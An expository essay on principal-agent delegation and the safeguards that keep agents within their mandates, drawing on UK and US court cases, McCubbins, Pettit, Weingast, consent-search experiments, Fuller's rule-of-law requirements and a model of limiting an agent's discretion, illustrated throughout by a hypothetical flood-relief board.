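# Keeping an agent within its mandate: rights, rule-of-law form, recording and objection, conflict declaration and audit, and adjudication

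## Delegation, mandates and how agents exceed them

Delegation is giving another person or body a power to use on one's behalf. Legislatures delegate to agencies, shareholders to company boards, governments to central banks and clubs to their committees, and all these kinds of organisation have begun to delegate to AI systems. Political scientists and economists call the party that grants the power and limits its use the principal, and the party that acts under it the agent. The terms the principal sets for the agent are called the mandate, or terms of reference. Five kinds of safeguard for keeping agents within their mandates recur across law, government and business: rights that people hold against the agent, a duty to act through general and public rules, records to which others can object, declarations of conflicts of interest together with audit, and rulings by an independent tribunal.

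### Why principals delegate

People usually delegate because they lack time or expertise. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, an essay on the US Congress and its agencies, the political scientist Mathew McCubbins compares a legislature that leaves the details of a law to officials to a patient who visits a doctor. Neither could do the work as well alone, and both have other things to do. The doctor may pass part of the work to a specialist, forming a chain in which the doctor is the patient's agent and the specialist's principal.

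Another reason to delegate is commitment. A parliament may have plenty of time and economists but lack confidence in how it will behave in the month before an election. Politicians who draw electoral boundaries or set interest rates have a stake in the outcome, since both can affect whether they keep their seats. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) applies to them the maxim that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Many countries have accordingly given the drawing of boundaries to electoral commissions and the setting of interest rates to central banks, with parliament keeping only hands-off control.

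When a principal delegates in order to bind itself, its current wishes are the wrong standard for judging the agent's conduct. Agency loss is the gap between what the agent does and what the principal authorised and wanted. What the principal authorised and what it wants rarely differ when the agent is a doctor or a plumber, but they can differ sharply when the agent is a central bank. A governor who refuses the finance minister's request for lower interest rates disappoints the current government but keeps to the mandate.

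### Why agents stray

In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), Kiewiet and McCubbins set out to refute the belief that Congress in effect abdicates when it delegates, though they did not think delegation was safe. Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists three problems. The principal cannot see everything the agent does (hidden action) or know everything the agent knows (hidden information). Also, any power large enough for the job can be turned against whoever granted it, a problem called Madison's dilemma after James Madison's remarks on government in the *Federalist Papers*.

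McCubbins's essay gives three conditions that must all hold before agency loss occurs. The agent can act without asking first, so the principal faces an accomplished fact. The agent and the principal want different things. And the principal has no effective check afterwards, perhaps because it cannot judge an expert's work or because its own members cannot agree on a response. Disagreement among members is an acute problem for Congress. Overturning an agency's decision by statute normally takes both chambers and the president, so an agency that pleases any one of them is usually safe.

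A check can work without being used, because officials who know that Congress can cut their budget tend to avoid whatever would provoke it. As evidence, McCubbins cites a study by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, who found that the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, changed its mix of cases when the membership of the relevant Senate committee changed after the 1978 election. This is decent evidence of obedience but weaker evidence that the Commission kept to its mandate, because the whole Congress writes a statute, while a single committee seems to have influenced the agency here. McCubbins concedes that proof of a committee's influence is not reassuring when the committee, an agency and an industry have come to an arrangement among themselves.

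Supervision also takes money and attention. McCubbins calls these agency costs, and accepts that losses and costs together can exceed the gains from delegation. He and Arthur Lupia argue that delegation can still succeed if either the principal can tell the agent's beneficial acts from its harmful ones or the agent has some reason to care how the principal fares. The principal needs enough information to infer, with some accuracy, whose interests the agent is serving, but does not have to master the technical detail.

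### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has four parts: a purpose, a subject matter, a set of powers and a set of limits. Suppose a regional assembly sets up a five-member flood-relief board after a river bursts its banks, and gives it a fund. The board's purpose is to help flooded households make their homes habitable again. Its subject matter is households in the district of Eastmere whose homes took in water. Its powers are to invite applications, send inspectors and award grants. Its limits are that it may not give a household more than £20,000, give grants to businesses, or lend or invest the fund. The mandate leaves some choices to the board's discretion, such as which applications to take first, what evidence to ask for and how much to pay below the ceiling.

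Real mandates can be divided into the same parts. The House of Lords case *Mayor and Corporation of Westminster v. London and North-Western Railway Co* (1905) concerned a section of the Public Health (London) Act 1891. The section's purpose was to provide public lavatories, and its subject matter was the places in the authority's own district where the authority thought they were necessary. The authority had powers to build, to spend and to use the soil beneath the roads, with the limit that it could not touch the footway next to buildings. The Act contained no rule on size, design or means of access, so the authority had discretion over these.

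The purpose of a mandate is often unwritten. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006, Section 171*, a director must follow the company's constitution and "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred". According to the section's official note, the proper purpose depends on the circumstances of each case. To identify it, judges look at the problem the power was meant to deal with, the wording and its effect, and the business setting. How broadly a principal should define the four parts of a mandate is a question about rules.

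### Three ways of straying

An agent may act without authority. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". *Thirty years of ultra vires* counts nearly 600 derivatives transactions that the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham entered into between 1987 and 1989. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the council had no capacity to make such contracts, so they were void. Neither good motives nor profits would have made them valid. The flood-relief board makes the same error if it pays a family in the next valley, however great the family's need.

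An agent may also use a real power for the wrong purpose. Westminster City Council could lawfully sell council homes for a housing purpose. The House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001) recounts that in February 1987 some leading members of the majority party picked eight "key wards" where sales would increase, with a target of 2,200 more Conservative supporters there. Officers received the figures, and leading members tracked progress against them. In papers from the time, "new residents" and "new electors" were often euphemisms for likely Conservative voters. According to the Law Gazette, Lord Bingham held that using such a power for a party's electoral advantage is unlawful, and the auditor put the council's loss at about £31 million, a figure that later rose to £42 million.

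Company boards can also exceed their mandate by using a power for the wrong purpose. In the UK Supreme Court case *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), the directors of an oil company believed that two investors, who together held 39 per cent of the shares, were trying to take control cheaply. The company's articles allowed the board to suspend the votes of shareholders who gave inadequate answers about who had interests in their shares. The board had reasonable cause to think the answers were inadequate, and it suspended the investors' votes six days before a general meeting. But the trial judge found that four of the six directors had cared only about the result of that meeting, according to the Supreme Court's press summary. The board had the power in order to get information from shareholders, protect the company while it lacked that information, and punish a failure to supply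 it. Influencing the vote was not one of those purposes, so the court held the suspension invalid.

In that case, Lord Sumption distinguished excess of power from abuse of power. Excess of power is an act beyond the scope of the document that grants the power. Abuse of power is an act within that scope but done for an improper reason, so a court must ask what was in the decision-makers' minds. Anyone can detect the excess in the grant to the next valley by comparing it with the mandate. But suppose the board pays only eligible Eastmere households and stays under the ceiling, but starts with the streets most likely to vote for the assembly's ruling party. Each payment looks correct, and somebody has to find out why the board chose that order. When directors have both proper and improper purposes, Sumption and one colleague would have asked whether they would have made the same decision without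 the improper one. The other three justices declined to commit themselves.

Finally, an agent may do the authorised job badly. The House of Lords had all three complaints before it in 1905. Westminster council had built underground lavatories in the middle of Parliament Street, with a staircase on each side of the road and a passage ten feet wide between them. The works extended onto the footway, which was plainly unauthorised, and the council had to remove the encroachment. The railway company that owned the neighbouring block also alleged that the lavatories were a pretext for building a pedestrian subway. Lord Macnaghten found no proof of that and believed the committee chairman, who had sworn that the lavatories were the primary object. The remaining complaint was that the works were too big. Lord Lindley knew of no authority for stopping a public body because its work was "larger or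 handsomer and more costly" than necessary, unless it was using the statutory power merely as a pretext for something else.

The boundaries are not always clear. Macnaghten saw the passage as sensible provision against crowding. Lord James, dissenting, noted that it was four feet wider than an approach to the lavatories needed, and concluded that the council had built a subway that Parliament had never authorised.

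The five safeguards mainly address acts done without authority or for the wrong purpose. A board that pays the right families too slowly, or trusts a bad surveyor, has also failed its principal, but an overseer who corrects every such failing ends up doing the board's job, and the principal loses the expertise for which it delegated. Audit covers some of these failings. Lindley left open whether an auditor might disallow needless expense on an otherwise lawful project.

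### Four controls in the hands of the principal

Kiewiet and McCubbins name four ways a principal can limit agency loss, two before the agent starts work and two after. Wikisum summarizes them as contract design, screening and selection, monitoring and reporting, and institutional checks.

Contract design means setting the terms of the delegation, including the procedure the agent must follow. McCubbins thinks the burden of proof may be the most important of these terms. A company must prove a new drug safe and effective before selling it in the United States. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove a new chemical hazardous before regulating it. Fewer new drugs reached the market in the United States than in other countries, while the agency had regulated none of the 50,000 chemicals potentially within its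 reach, except those that posed an imminent risk. Drugs and industrial chemicals differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the opposite burdens of proof probably contributed to these outcomes.

Selection means choosing an agent who is already inclined to act as the principal wants. Parties in Congress, for instance, tend to choose leaders from the ideological middle of the party. Choosing loyal agents and paying them well enough that they want to keep the post are alternatives to the five safeguards, because they rely on the agent's motives rather than enforcing the mandate.

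Monitoring comes in two forms. Police-patrol oversight inspects a sample of the agent's conduct without waiting for a complaint, while fire-alarm oversight starts when an affected party complains. McCubbins argues that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do the monitoring and the complaints concern things their voters care about. Both forms depend on information that the agent may be able to shape. An institutional check gives another body a say over the agent's acts. For example, in the original American scheme for workplace safety, one institute had to identify a hazard before a separate agency could issue a rule about it.

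### Control by contestation

In that scheme, a flooded household mostly serves to alert the assembly to problems. *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government* (Pettit, 2001) starts from the household's position and asks how a state that can coerce people can avoid holding arbitrary power over them. Much of the answer is that officials must give reasons. A parliament can appeal directly to a common interest such as defence, but a commission or department has the narrower task of showing that its decision follows from its terms of reference. Citizens can then argue before a court, a tribunal, a parliamentary committee or a public gathering that the reason is bad or does not support the decision.

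Pettit later compared this kind of control with a newspaper editor's. An editor exercises interventional control by rejecting articles or sending them back, and inhibitory control when writers tone down articles in advance because they know the editor's views. The editor also has what Pettit calls virtual control over articles that go through untouched, since the editor could have stepped in.

Virtual control is the doubtful kind. An editor sees every article before it runs, but a family in Eastmere may never learn why the board turned it down, so we can't tell from its silence whether it accepts the decision. Pettit argues that control requires only that the decision would have been different if people's views had been different. That can hold only where people can find out what the agent did and reach someone with the power to change it. Pettit does insist that the bodies hearing a challenge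 be separate from those that made the decision.

Challenging decisions one at a time wears people out. To make challenges less often necessary, Pettit adds constitutional limits enforced by an independent court, consultation before decisions, and arm's-length posts such as the auditor's. His *International Representation by State-independent Bodies* uses the electoral commission to show how such pressures can constrain an unelected body. The commission must be impartial and expert, applies criteria of fairness that the public accepts, and faces outside scrutiny, so it has reason to decide as the people would presumably want.

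The most recent versions are even closer to the five safeguards. Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, distinguishes three kinds of device. Disciplinary devices constrain government from within, and include individual rights, rule-of-law requirements and an independent judiciary. Contestatory devices let citizens or their proxies challenge government, and include protest through the courts or the media and inspectorates acting for the public. Selectional devices settle who holds office. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, adds independent bodies that audit other authorities, and proposes as a test of the whole arrangement that people who lose out should have reason to think it was just tough luck. In Eastmere, a family whose turn on a published list came just after the money ran out would have reason to think so, but a family that watched the board chair's own street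 get paid first would not. Pettit is arguing about when power is acceptable, and does not measure whether agents open to challenge exceed their mandates less often.

### From a limit to a consequence

A safeguard binds an agent only if someone states a limit, a breach leaves a trace, someone notices the breach and challenges it, someone rules on the challenge, and the ruling has consequences.

The oil company's case included all six. The Companies Act and the company's articles set the limit, and the board's deliberations on 30 May 2013 left evidence from which a judge could work out its purpose. The articles required the company to send affected shareholders a copy of any restriction notice, so the two investors were almost certain to find out. They went to court on 4 June, the day before the general meeting. The trial judge ruled for them, the Court of Appeal against them, and the UK Supreme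 Court for them again in December 2015. The company gave undertakings on the day they sued that let them vote while the validity of the restrictions was in dispute.

Few people can enforce a limit as easily as an investor with a large stake and a legal team. A flooded household may not know the limit, see the board's papers or have the money to sue, so the safeguards have to provide the information and money it lacks.

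| Safeguard | Nearest of the four controls | Link it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Rights against the agent | Contract design | States a limit and gives a particular person grounds to challenge |
| General, public rules | Contract design | States limits in advance, so that outsiders can notice a departure |
| Recording and objection | Monitoring, by reports and fire alarms | Recording leaves the trace; objectors notice and challenge |
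| Conflict declaration and audit | Monitoring, by reports and police patrols | Declaration leaves a trace of the agent's private interest; auditors notice |
| Adjudication | Institutional check | Rules on the challenge and can order a remedy |

The safeguards only partly control the last link, the consequences. A tribunal can cancel a decision or order a payment, but the principal usually keeps control of dismissals and budgets. Whether a penalty deters also depends on the odds of detection, a calculation that matters most for audit. The consequences do not always fall on the agent. In the Westminster housing case, the auditor held three councillors and three officers personally liable for the loss, but when the Hammersmith contracts turned out to be void, much of the cost fell on the banks that had dealt with the council.

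## Rights held by the people the agent acts on

A right removes certain acts from an agent's mandate, whatever their purpose. Suppose the regional assembly gives every household in Eastmere the right to keep the flood-relief board's inspectors out of its home. An inspector who walks in uninvited exceeds the mandate even if the visit exposes a false claim and saves the fund £20,000. Establishing this doesn't require asking what the board was trying to achieve, whereas in the Westminster housing case and the oil company case, judges had to work out what people had been thinking.

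The right also makes the limit public, so the inspector, the householder and the neighbours can all know where it lies. It belongs to the householder, who minds having a stranger in the kitchen far more than the assembly does. The right gives the householder grounds for a complaint, though a tribunal's rules on standing decide whether it will hear one.

Constitutional rights work the same way on a larger scale. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) describes them as priorities that the law imposes on a government. If a constitution prohibits torture, the government may not torture even when it would be expedient, and the legislature may not pass a law allowing it, even to fight terrorism.

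### Claims and immunities

A ban on torture and a ban on legislating for torture give people different kinds of right, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. A person has a claim when someone else owes them a duty, as when the police have a duty not to torture a suspect. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change their legal position. Where courts can strike down statutes, a suspect keeps their legal protection against torture even if the legislature votes for a law permitting it.

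When an agent violates a claim, the victim can only seek a penalty or compensation after the act is done. An act barred by an immunity, such as the oil company's suspension of two investors' votes, has no legal effect. Immunities can also shift the burden of going to court. If the assembly provides that the board cannot reclaim a grant after twelve months, a household that receives a late demand owes nothing and can ignore it, while the board would have to sue for the money and would lose.

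But an immunity only helps against acts that need legal effect, such as contracts, orders, licences and votes. It will not stop a physical act, such as an inspector opening a door. It also depends on other people treating the void act as void. A bank that freezes an account because of an invalid order does as much harm as one acting on a valid order, at least until someone corrects the mistake.

### Why a bystander stays out

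Rulers can ignore both kinds of right if nobody resists. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his account, officials respect a limit only when it is in their own interest to do so, and that depends on how citizens will respond if officials violate it.

A numerical example shows the difficulty. Groups A and B each hold 8, and the ruler can take 3 from one of them. A group loses 1 if it challenges the ruler, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join it. Suppose the ruler targets A.

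| | B stays out | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | A has 5, B has 8 | A has 5, B has 7 |
| A challenges | A has 4, B has 8 | A has 7, B has 7 |

Whatever A does, B gets 8 by staying out and 7 by joining in, so B stays out. A can predict this, so it must choose between giving in (5) and resisting alone (4). A gives in and the ruler keeps the 3. The two groups then have 13 in total, compared with the 14 they would have had after a joint challenge.

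The ruler has good reason to take from only one group at a time. If it took 3 from each, both groups would have 7 after a joint challenge and 5 after submitting, so each would want to challenge the ruler as long as it expected the other to.

B's calculation changes if the situation recurs. Suppose the groups agree that both will challenge any taking from either of them. If one ever stays out, the other will never help it again, and the ruler will take 3 from both in every later round. Joining gives B 7 now and 8 in each later round. Staying out gives B 8 now and 5 in each later round, so B gains 1 now but loses 3 in every round after that. If B values something in the next round at a fraction δ of its value now, joining is worthwhile when 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means when δ is at least one quarter, so B doesn't need much patience. A ruler who expects a joint challenge takes nothing,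 so neither group ever has to bear the loss from challenging.

The agreement works only if both groups count the same acts as takings. If A sees a new levy as theft and B sees it as an ordinary tax, B will stay out in good faith, A will feel betrayed, and the agreement will collapse. A written right can settle the definition before the dispute begins. Weingast considers such an agreement hard for citizens to reach on their own. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) observes that constitutions often come out of crises and gives England's Glorious Revolution as a main example.

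Repeating the game does not guarantee the good outcome. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) points out that the repeated game has another stable pattern, in which the ruler takes from A forever and B never acts. A written right gives people a reason to expect resistance rather than submission, but it cannot make them resist.

Cason and Mui also tested the game on students at two universities, who played for money in groups of one leader and two responders. Their version was harsher than the one above. A successful taking cost the victim 6 and brought the leader 3, and the leader passed 1 of that to the other responder as a bribe. Leaders who met new responders every round, with no communication between the responders, took from somebody in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds cut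 the figure to 67.4 per cent. When groups broke up at random, after eight rounds on average, the figure was 87.9 per cent, not significantly lower than with new responders every round.

Letting the two responders privately signal whether they meant to resist helped about as much as repetition did. Takings fell to 75.3 per cent among strangers and to below 45 per cent in the long-lasting groups. The bystander's signal mattered most. The responders hardly ever resisted together unless the bystander signalled resistance, and they did so between 48 and 70 per cent of the time when both signalled it.

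The leaders found a counter-strategy that Weingast's analysis leaves out, which was to target bystanders who had helped the victim. In one set of eight-round games in which the takings became entrenched, nine leaders met resistance only from the bystander in the first round, and eight of them made that bystander the next victim. When Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, bystanders resisted 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent without the shuffling.

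Everyone in these games saw exactly what the leader had done, so the line was about as clear as possible, but in most versions leaders usually crossed it anyway. A clear line probably does little to restrain leaders unless bystanders can also talk to the victim and help without becoming the next target.

### Which written rights hold

According to *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*, the average national constitution had 20 rights in 1946 and 42 in 2016. Governments do not keep all these promises, and David Law and Mila Versteeg measured the shortfall in "Sham Constitutions" by scoring how far countries uphold three types of right: personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. The worst scores go to countries that promise a great deal and deliver little, as Law (2012) explains in *Uganda at 50 and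 the problem of "sham constitutions"*. Sudan came bottom, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Despite its abuses, Uganda was not among the worst 25.

The scores measure broken promises rather than repression, so a government that promises almost nothing cannot score very badly, however it behaves. They show that a constitutional right often does not limit a government at all, but they do not show whether the people of Sudan would have been worse off without the constitutional text.

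Adam Chilton and Versteeg (2020) took up that second question in *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, which combines worldwide statistics with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. Their summary, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, reports that many constitutional rights are not associated with better outcomes, including free speech, the ban on torture, freedom of movement, education and healthcare. The rights to form unions and political parties and the freedom of religion are associated with better outcomes.

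Chilton and Versteeg argue that the successful rights are those people exercise through organisations. A union or a church has its own reasons to defend the right that lets it exist, and the means to do so, while a person whom the police have tortured may have neither money nor allies. This fits the game well because union members meet repeatedly, talk to each other and share the burden of a challenge, so they are less likely to stand aside when a government picks on one of them.

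Countries with strong unions may also be the ones that write union rights into their constitutions, in which case the text might have no effect. Chilton and Versteeg's earlier study of six political rights, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), used a statistical method meant to reduce this kind of selection bias. In his review essay *Empirical constitutional studies* (2023), Dyevre accepts that isolating causal effects is a serious problem in this field but considers the book's results credible. Even the successful rights have modest effects. The book's publisher compares them to speed bumps, which slow a government bent on repression but may not stop it.

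The evidence against long lists of rights is weaker, but it matters to anyone writing a mandate. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) compared the number of rights in a constitution, out of a possible 102, with a score for the country's actual rights record, using data on up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. Moving from a short list (the 10th percentile) to a long one (the 90th) was associated with a record about half a standard deviation worse. They also followed 96 new constitutions and found that countries in the top quarter for number of rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation below the rest.

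Chilton and Versteeg say they cannot prove causation, and the simple trend over time points the other way: the number of rights and the average human rights record both rose after the war. But their mechanism is plausible. More rights mean more conflicts between rights, and a government can then violate one in the name of another. In Russia, whose 1993 constitution lists many rights, Vladimir Putin's government cited religious freedom, human dignity and the protection of children and families to justify restrictions on free speech and gender equality. Chilton and Versteeg connect this to Weingast's problem. People can unite against a violation only if they agree that one has happened, and it is hard to agree when the government quotes the same constitution as its critics.

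A long list of rights can still work if someone sets priorities among them. Chilton and Versteeg mention proportionality review, in which a court asks whether the government limited a right for a legitimate reason and no more than necessary. Germany's post-war constitution is their example of this working well. The drawback is that proportionality review replaces a clear rule with a judgement, so the holder of a right can no longer be sure in advance that their claim is valid.

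### Giving a right up when asked

The holder of a claim can usually waive it. If the householder in Eastmere says "come in", the inspector's visit is lawful. Such a right therefore limits the agent only when people are willing to refuse, and many find refusing very hard.

In the United States, consent is the legal basis for more than 90 per cent of warrantless police searches. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns tested how freely people give it. An experimenter asked 103 students, one at a time, to unlock their phones and hand them over so that the experimenter could take them out of the room and "check for some things". One hundred did so, most of them without hesitation. When a separate group of 100 students imagined the same request, only 28 per cent thought they would comply, and 14 per cent thought a reasonable person would.

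Telling people that they can refuse is the obvious remedy, but in a second experiment it had no statistically significant effect on how many students handed over their phones. The experimenter told some of the students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or pay. Of the students who heard this notice, 81 per cent knew they could refuse without penalty, against 30 per cent of those who did not hear it. But 83 per cent still handed over their phones, compared with 90 per cent without the notice. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, though probably not a large one.

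Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure is social: people know they can refuse, but they don't want to be rude or look suspicious to the person in front of them. They later repeated the test with phone and bag searches in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024). Greco reports in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (2024) that about 95 per cent of people complied in one of the new experiments, while outsiders had predicted 44 per cent.

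Drivers in real traffic stops consent at similar rates to the students in the experiment, although a university experimenter is not a police officer and students may trust the university to treat them well. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search and 16,225 agreed. When Ohio began requiring officers to tell drivers that they were free to go before asking to search, consent rates did not fall. Consent was somewhat less common in Illinois, where about 85 per cent of white drivers and 88 per cent of minority drivers agreed from 2015 to 2018, according to data cited by IFEX, a free-expression network.

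These results apply directly to bodies like the flood-relief board. If households also had the right to keep their bank statements private, and an inspector about to recommend or refuse a grant politely asked to see them, nearly everyone would hand them over. The assembly could tell the board not to ask, or it could make the right one that nobody can waive. New Jersey's supreme court did roughly the first when it barred officers who pull someone over for a traffic offence from requesting permission to search the car. Under either rule, a household that would gladly show its statements to get its money sooner loses the chance.

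### Whether rights protect the principal

The rights described so far benefit households, investors, drivers and suspects. The principal is somebody else, and its interests can suffer badly even when the agent respects everyone's rights. If the board pays a family in the next valley, the family gains and no household in Eastmere loses anything it was entitled to. If the board starts with the streets that vote for the ruling party, every household may still get its grant eventually. Rights can even work against the principal, as when a dishonest applicant uses them to keep inspectors from discovering that the cellar is dry.

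This objection is fair for rights meant only to protect people from harm, but a principal that writes the mandate can also choose rights so that straying from the mandate wrongs somebody who will notice. Suppose the assembly gives every eligible household the right to payment in order of application. The board can then no longer favour friendly streets without skipping households that have a right to be paid first. Those households will complain because they want their money, and their complaints give the assembly fire-alarm oversight and the information they contain. Similarly, the investors in the oil company case went to court to protect their own votes, and by winning they held the company's board to the purpose for which it had the power.

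The rights of outsiders can also influence the agent's own staff. Dragu and Polborn consider administrators who carry out a government's orders. If human rights laws are common knowledge, so that all the administrators know the gist and know that their colleagues know it too, the laws can shape what each expects the others to do when given an illegal order. An official who may well obey rather than refuse alone has more reason to refuse if she expects her colleagues to do the same. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a principal gains something from publicising outsiders' rights inside the agency as well as outside it.

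A principal can get only so much policing this way. An agent can buy off the people it has wronged, as the leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments tried to do with the bystanders. Cason and Mui note that a defendant facing several plaintiffs can settle with all of them for less than their claims are worth together by making them different offers. Right-holders also pursue only what hurts them. The grant to the next valley costs each Eastmere household a few pounds at most, and nobody will spend a year in dispute over that. To catch losses spread this thinly, the principal needs someone whose job is to look for them, such as an auditor.

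### What a right needs in order to bind

How useful a right is depends a good deal on how the assembly words it. A right to "fair treatment" from the board would be nearly useless, because the board and the household could both claim to be honouring it. If the right is instead to payment in order of application, from a list that anyone can read, a neighbour could check in a minute whether the board had honoured it.

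The household also has to know that it has the right. The board can print it on the application form, but the phone experiments suggest that people who must refuse or challenge an official in person will also need a way to act on it. A residents' association could write the awkward letter, share the cost of a dispute and keep the original complainant's name out of it, which would address several of the weaknesses seen in the laboratory.

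Finally, people need somewhere to take their complaints. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows why even an autocrat might want such a place. A leader who has won power is tempted not to pay the supporters who helped, and supporters who foresee this will not help. The leader's promise to pay becomes believable if the supporters have a court or council where they can jointly judge how the leader treats each of them, because cheating one supporter then risks losing the support of all.

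Many right-holders have no forum of this kind. People on UN sanctions lists long had no independent body to hear them, and China's constitution has the same gap on a much larger scale. *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*, a post on a constitutional law blog, quotes Professor Zhang, who argues that the constitution declares a long list of ideals but "lacks any meaningful mechanism for implementation". Even a Chinese citizen with a strong case may find no body with the authority to hold an official to the text.

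## Requiring the agent to act through general, public rules

A list of rights covers only the wrongs that the principal foresaw. The regional assembly can also require the flood-relief board to make decisions of every sort through general rules that the board publishes in advance and follows itself. This requirement, called rule-of-law form, leaves the content of the rules to the board.

### Fuller's eight requirements

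The best-known account of this form is *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller tells the story of King Rex, who wants to be a great lawgiver but fails in eight ways, and draws a requirement from each failure. The list below follows the philosopher David Luban's summary, quoted in *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025), and adds a breach that the flood-relief board might commit.

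| Requirement | A breach by the board |
|---|---|
| General | It has no criteria and settles each application on its own at the Tuesday meeting |
| Public | It scores homes with a points table that only its members have seen |
| Prospective | In June it makes uninsured homes ineligible and demands back the grants it paid them in April |
| Clear | It offers grants for "serious" damage and never explains the word |
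| Consistent | The form tells people to start repairs before applying, and the guidance disqualifies anyone who has started |
| Possible to obey | It insists on original receipts from people whose papers the flood destroyed |
| Stable | It changes the evidence it wants every fortnight, so builders' quotations are out of date before it reads them |
| Followed by officials | It promises to pay in order of application and pays the chair's street first |

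Fuller cared most about how these failures affect the people governed by the rules. He thought that judging someone by a secret or retroactive rule shows indifference to their ability to understand rules and run their own life. The assembly may share that concern, but it also has a self-interested reason to want all eight requirements met, because they make it harder for the board to stray from its mandate.

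### How form restrains

Suppose the chair wants the fund to pay for a cousin's £15,000 kitchen. A board that decides case by case can pay for that kitchen alone, but a board that can pay only under a general rule has to offer the same to everyone whose kitchen flooded as badly. With sixty such households, the total cost would be £900,000, and few chairs could persuade their colleagues to spend that much to help a cousin.

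An agent can evade a requirement to act through general rules by writing a rule that only one party fits. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 gave special treatment to a company incorporated on 13 June 1917 with its main office in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, a description meant for Phillips Petroleum. A principal that wants rules that are general in substance has to check whether their categories relate to the purpose of the mandate, and a date of incorporation rarely does.

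A published rule also lets outsiders check the agent's conduct against it, as a right to payment in order of application does. A critic who suspects the board of favouring the ruling party's streets no longer has to prove the members' motives, because such favouritism would be a departure from the rule that anyone can spot.

If rules must be prospective, the agent has to commit to them before it knows who will gain. A board that fixes its criteria before applications open cannot tailor them to the names on the forms. Prospective rules protect against favours to individuals better than against favours to groups. If the members already know which streets flooded and how each street votes, they can write a rule about terraced houses and have a good idea who it will help.

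### Rules and standards

A board that meets all eight requirements still has to choose how precise to be. It could promise £5,000 to every home where the water rose above 30 centimetres, which lawyers call a rule, or "a reasonable sum for the damage", which they call a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because everyone has to figure out what they mean in each case. Precision is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. A board with two thousand flooded ground floors should probably have a rule for them, but it can use its judgement for a rare case such as a single flooded houseboat.

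Precise rules also produce absurd results near the cutoff. A home with 29 centimetres of water and a ruined floor gets nothing, while one with 31 centimetres and a tiled floor gets £5,000. Fuller's last requirement doesn't settle what the board should do about this, because its two versions lead to different decisions. Under Luban's version, officials apply the law as it is written, so the first home gets nothing, whereas under Harmon's own summary they apply it consistently with its purpose, which could justify paying.

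The assembly faces the same choice when it writes the board's mandate, and so do developers when they write specifications for AI models. The assembly can fix every grant in advance, let the board decide the amounts, or let it decide them within limits.

### How much discretion to leave

Economists have a standard model of this problem, which *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces to work by Bengt Holmström in 1977. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows θ. The principal wants the action to equal θ, but the agent wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the action and θ, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The principal cannot reward or fine the agent, so it can only restrict which actions the agent may choose.

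In Eastmere, let 1 stand for £20,000 and θ for the sum that would make a particular home habitable. A board that enjoys being popular wants to pay too much, and b is the excess, so b = 0.1 means £2,000 too much.

With full discretion the agent always chooses θ + b, and the loss is b². With no discretion the principal does best by fixing the action at 0.5, and the loss averages 1/12, or about 0.083. The best simple limit is a ceiling at 1 − b. The agent then gets its way when θ is below 1 − 2b, at a loss of b² each time, and chooses the ceiling in all other cases, which adds (2/3)b³ to the average. The total is

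(1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) proves in an appendix that no other fixed set of permitted actions does better when b is below 0.5.

| Bias b | Ceiling | Loss, full discretion | Loss, ceiling | Loss, no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

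The ceiling is less than the worst-hit homes need. When b is 0.1, the board pays the ceiling of £18,000 to every home that needs between £16,000 and £20,000. That is too much for some and too little for others, but right on average for the group.

The ceiling matters little when the agent is fairly loyal. At b = 0.1 it cuts the loss by 13 per cent compared with full discretion, while removing all discretion would make the loss more than eight times as large. At b = 0.3 the ceiling cuts the loss by 40 per cent, and full discretion is slightly worse than none. At b = 0.5 the ceiling falls to 0.5, which the agent would choose every time, so the principal gains nothing by delegating.

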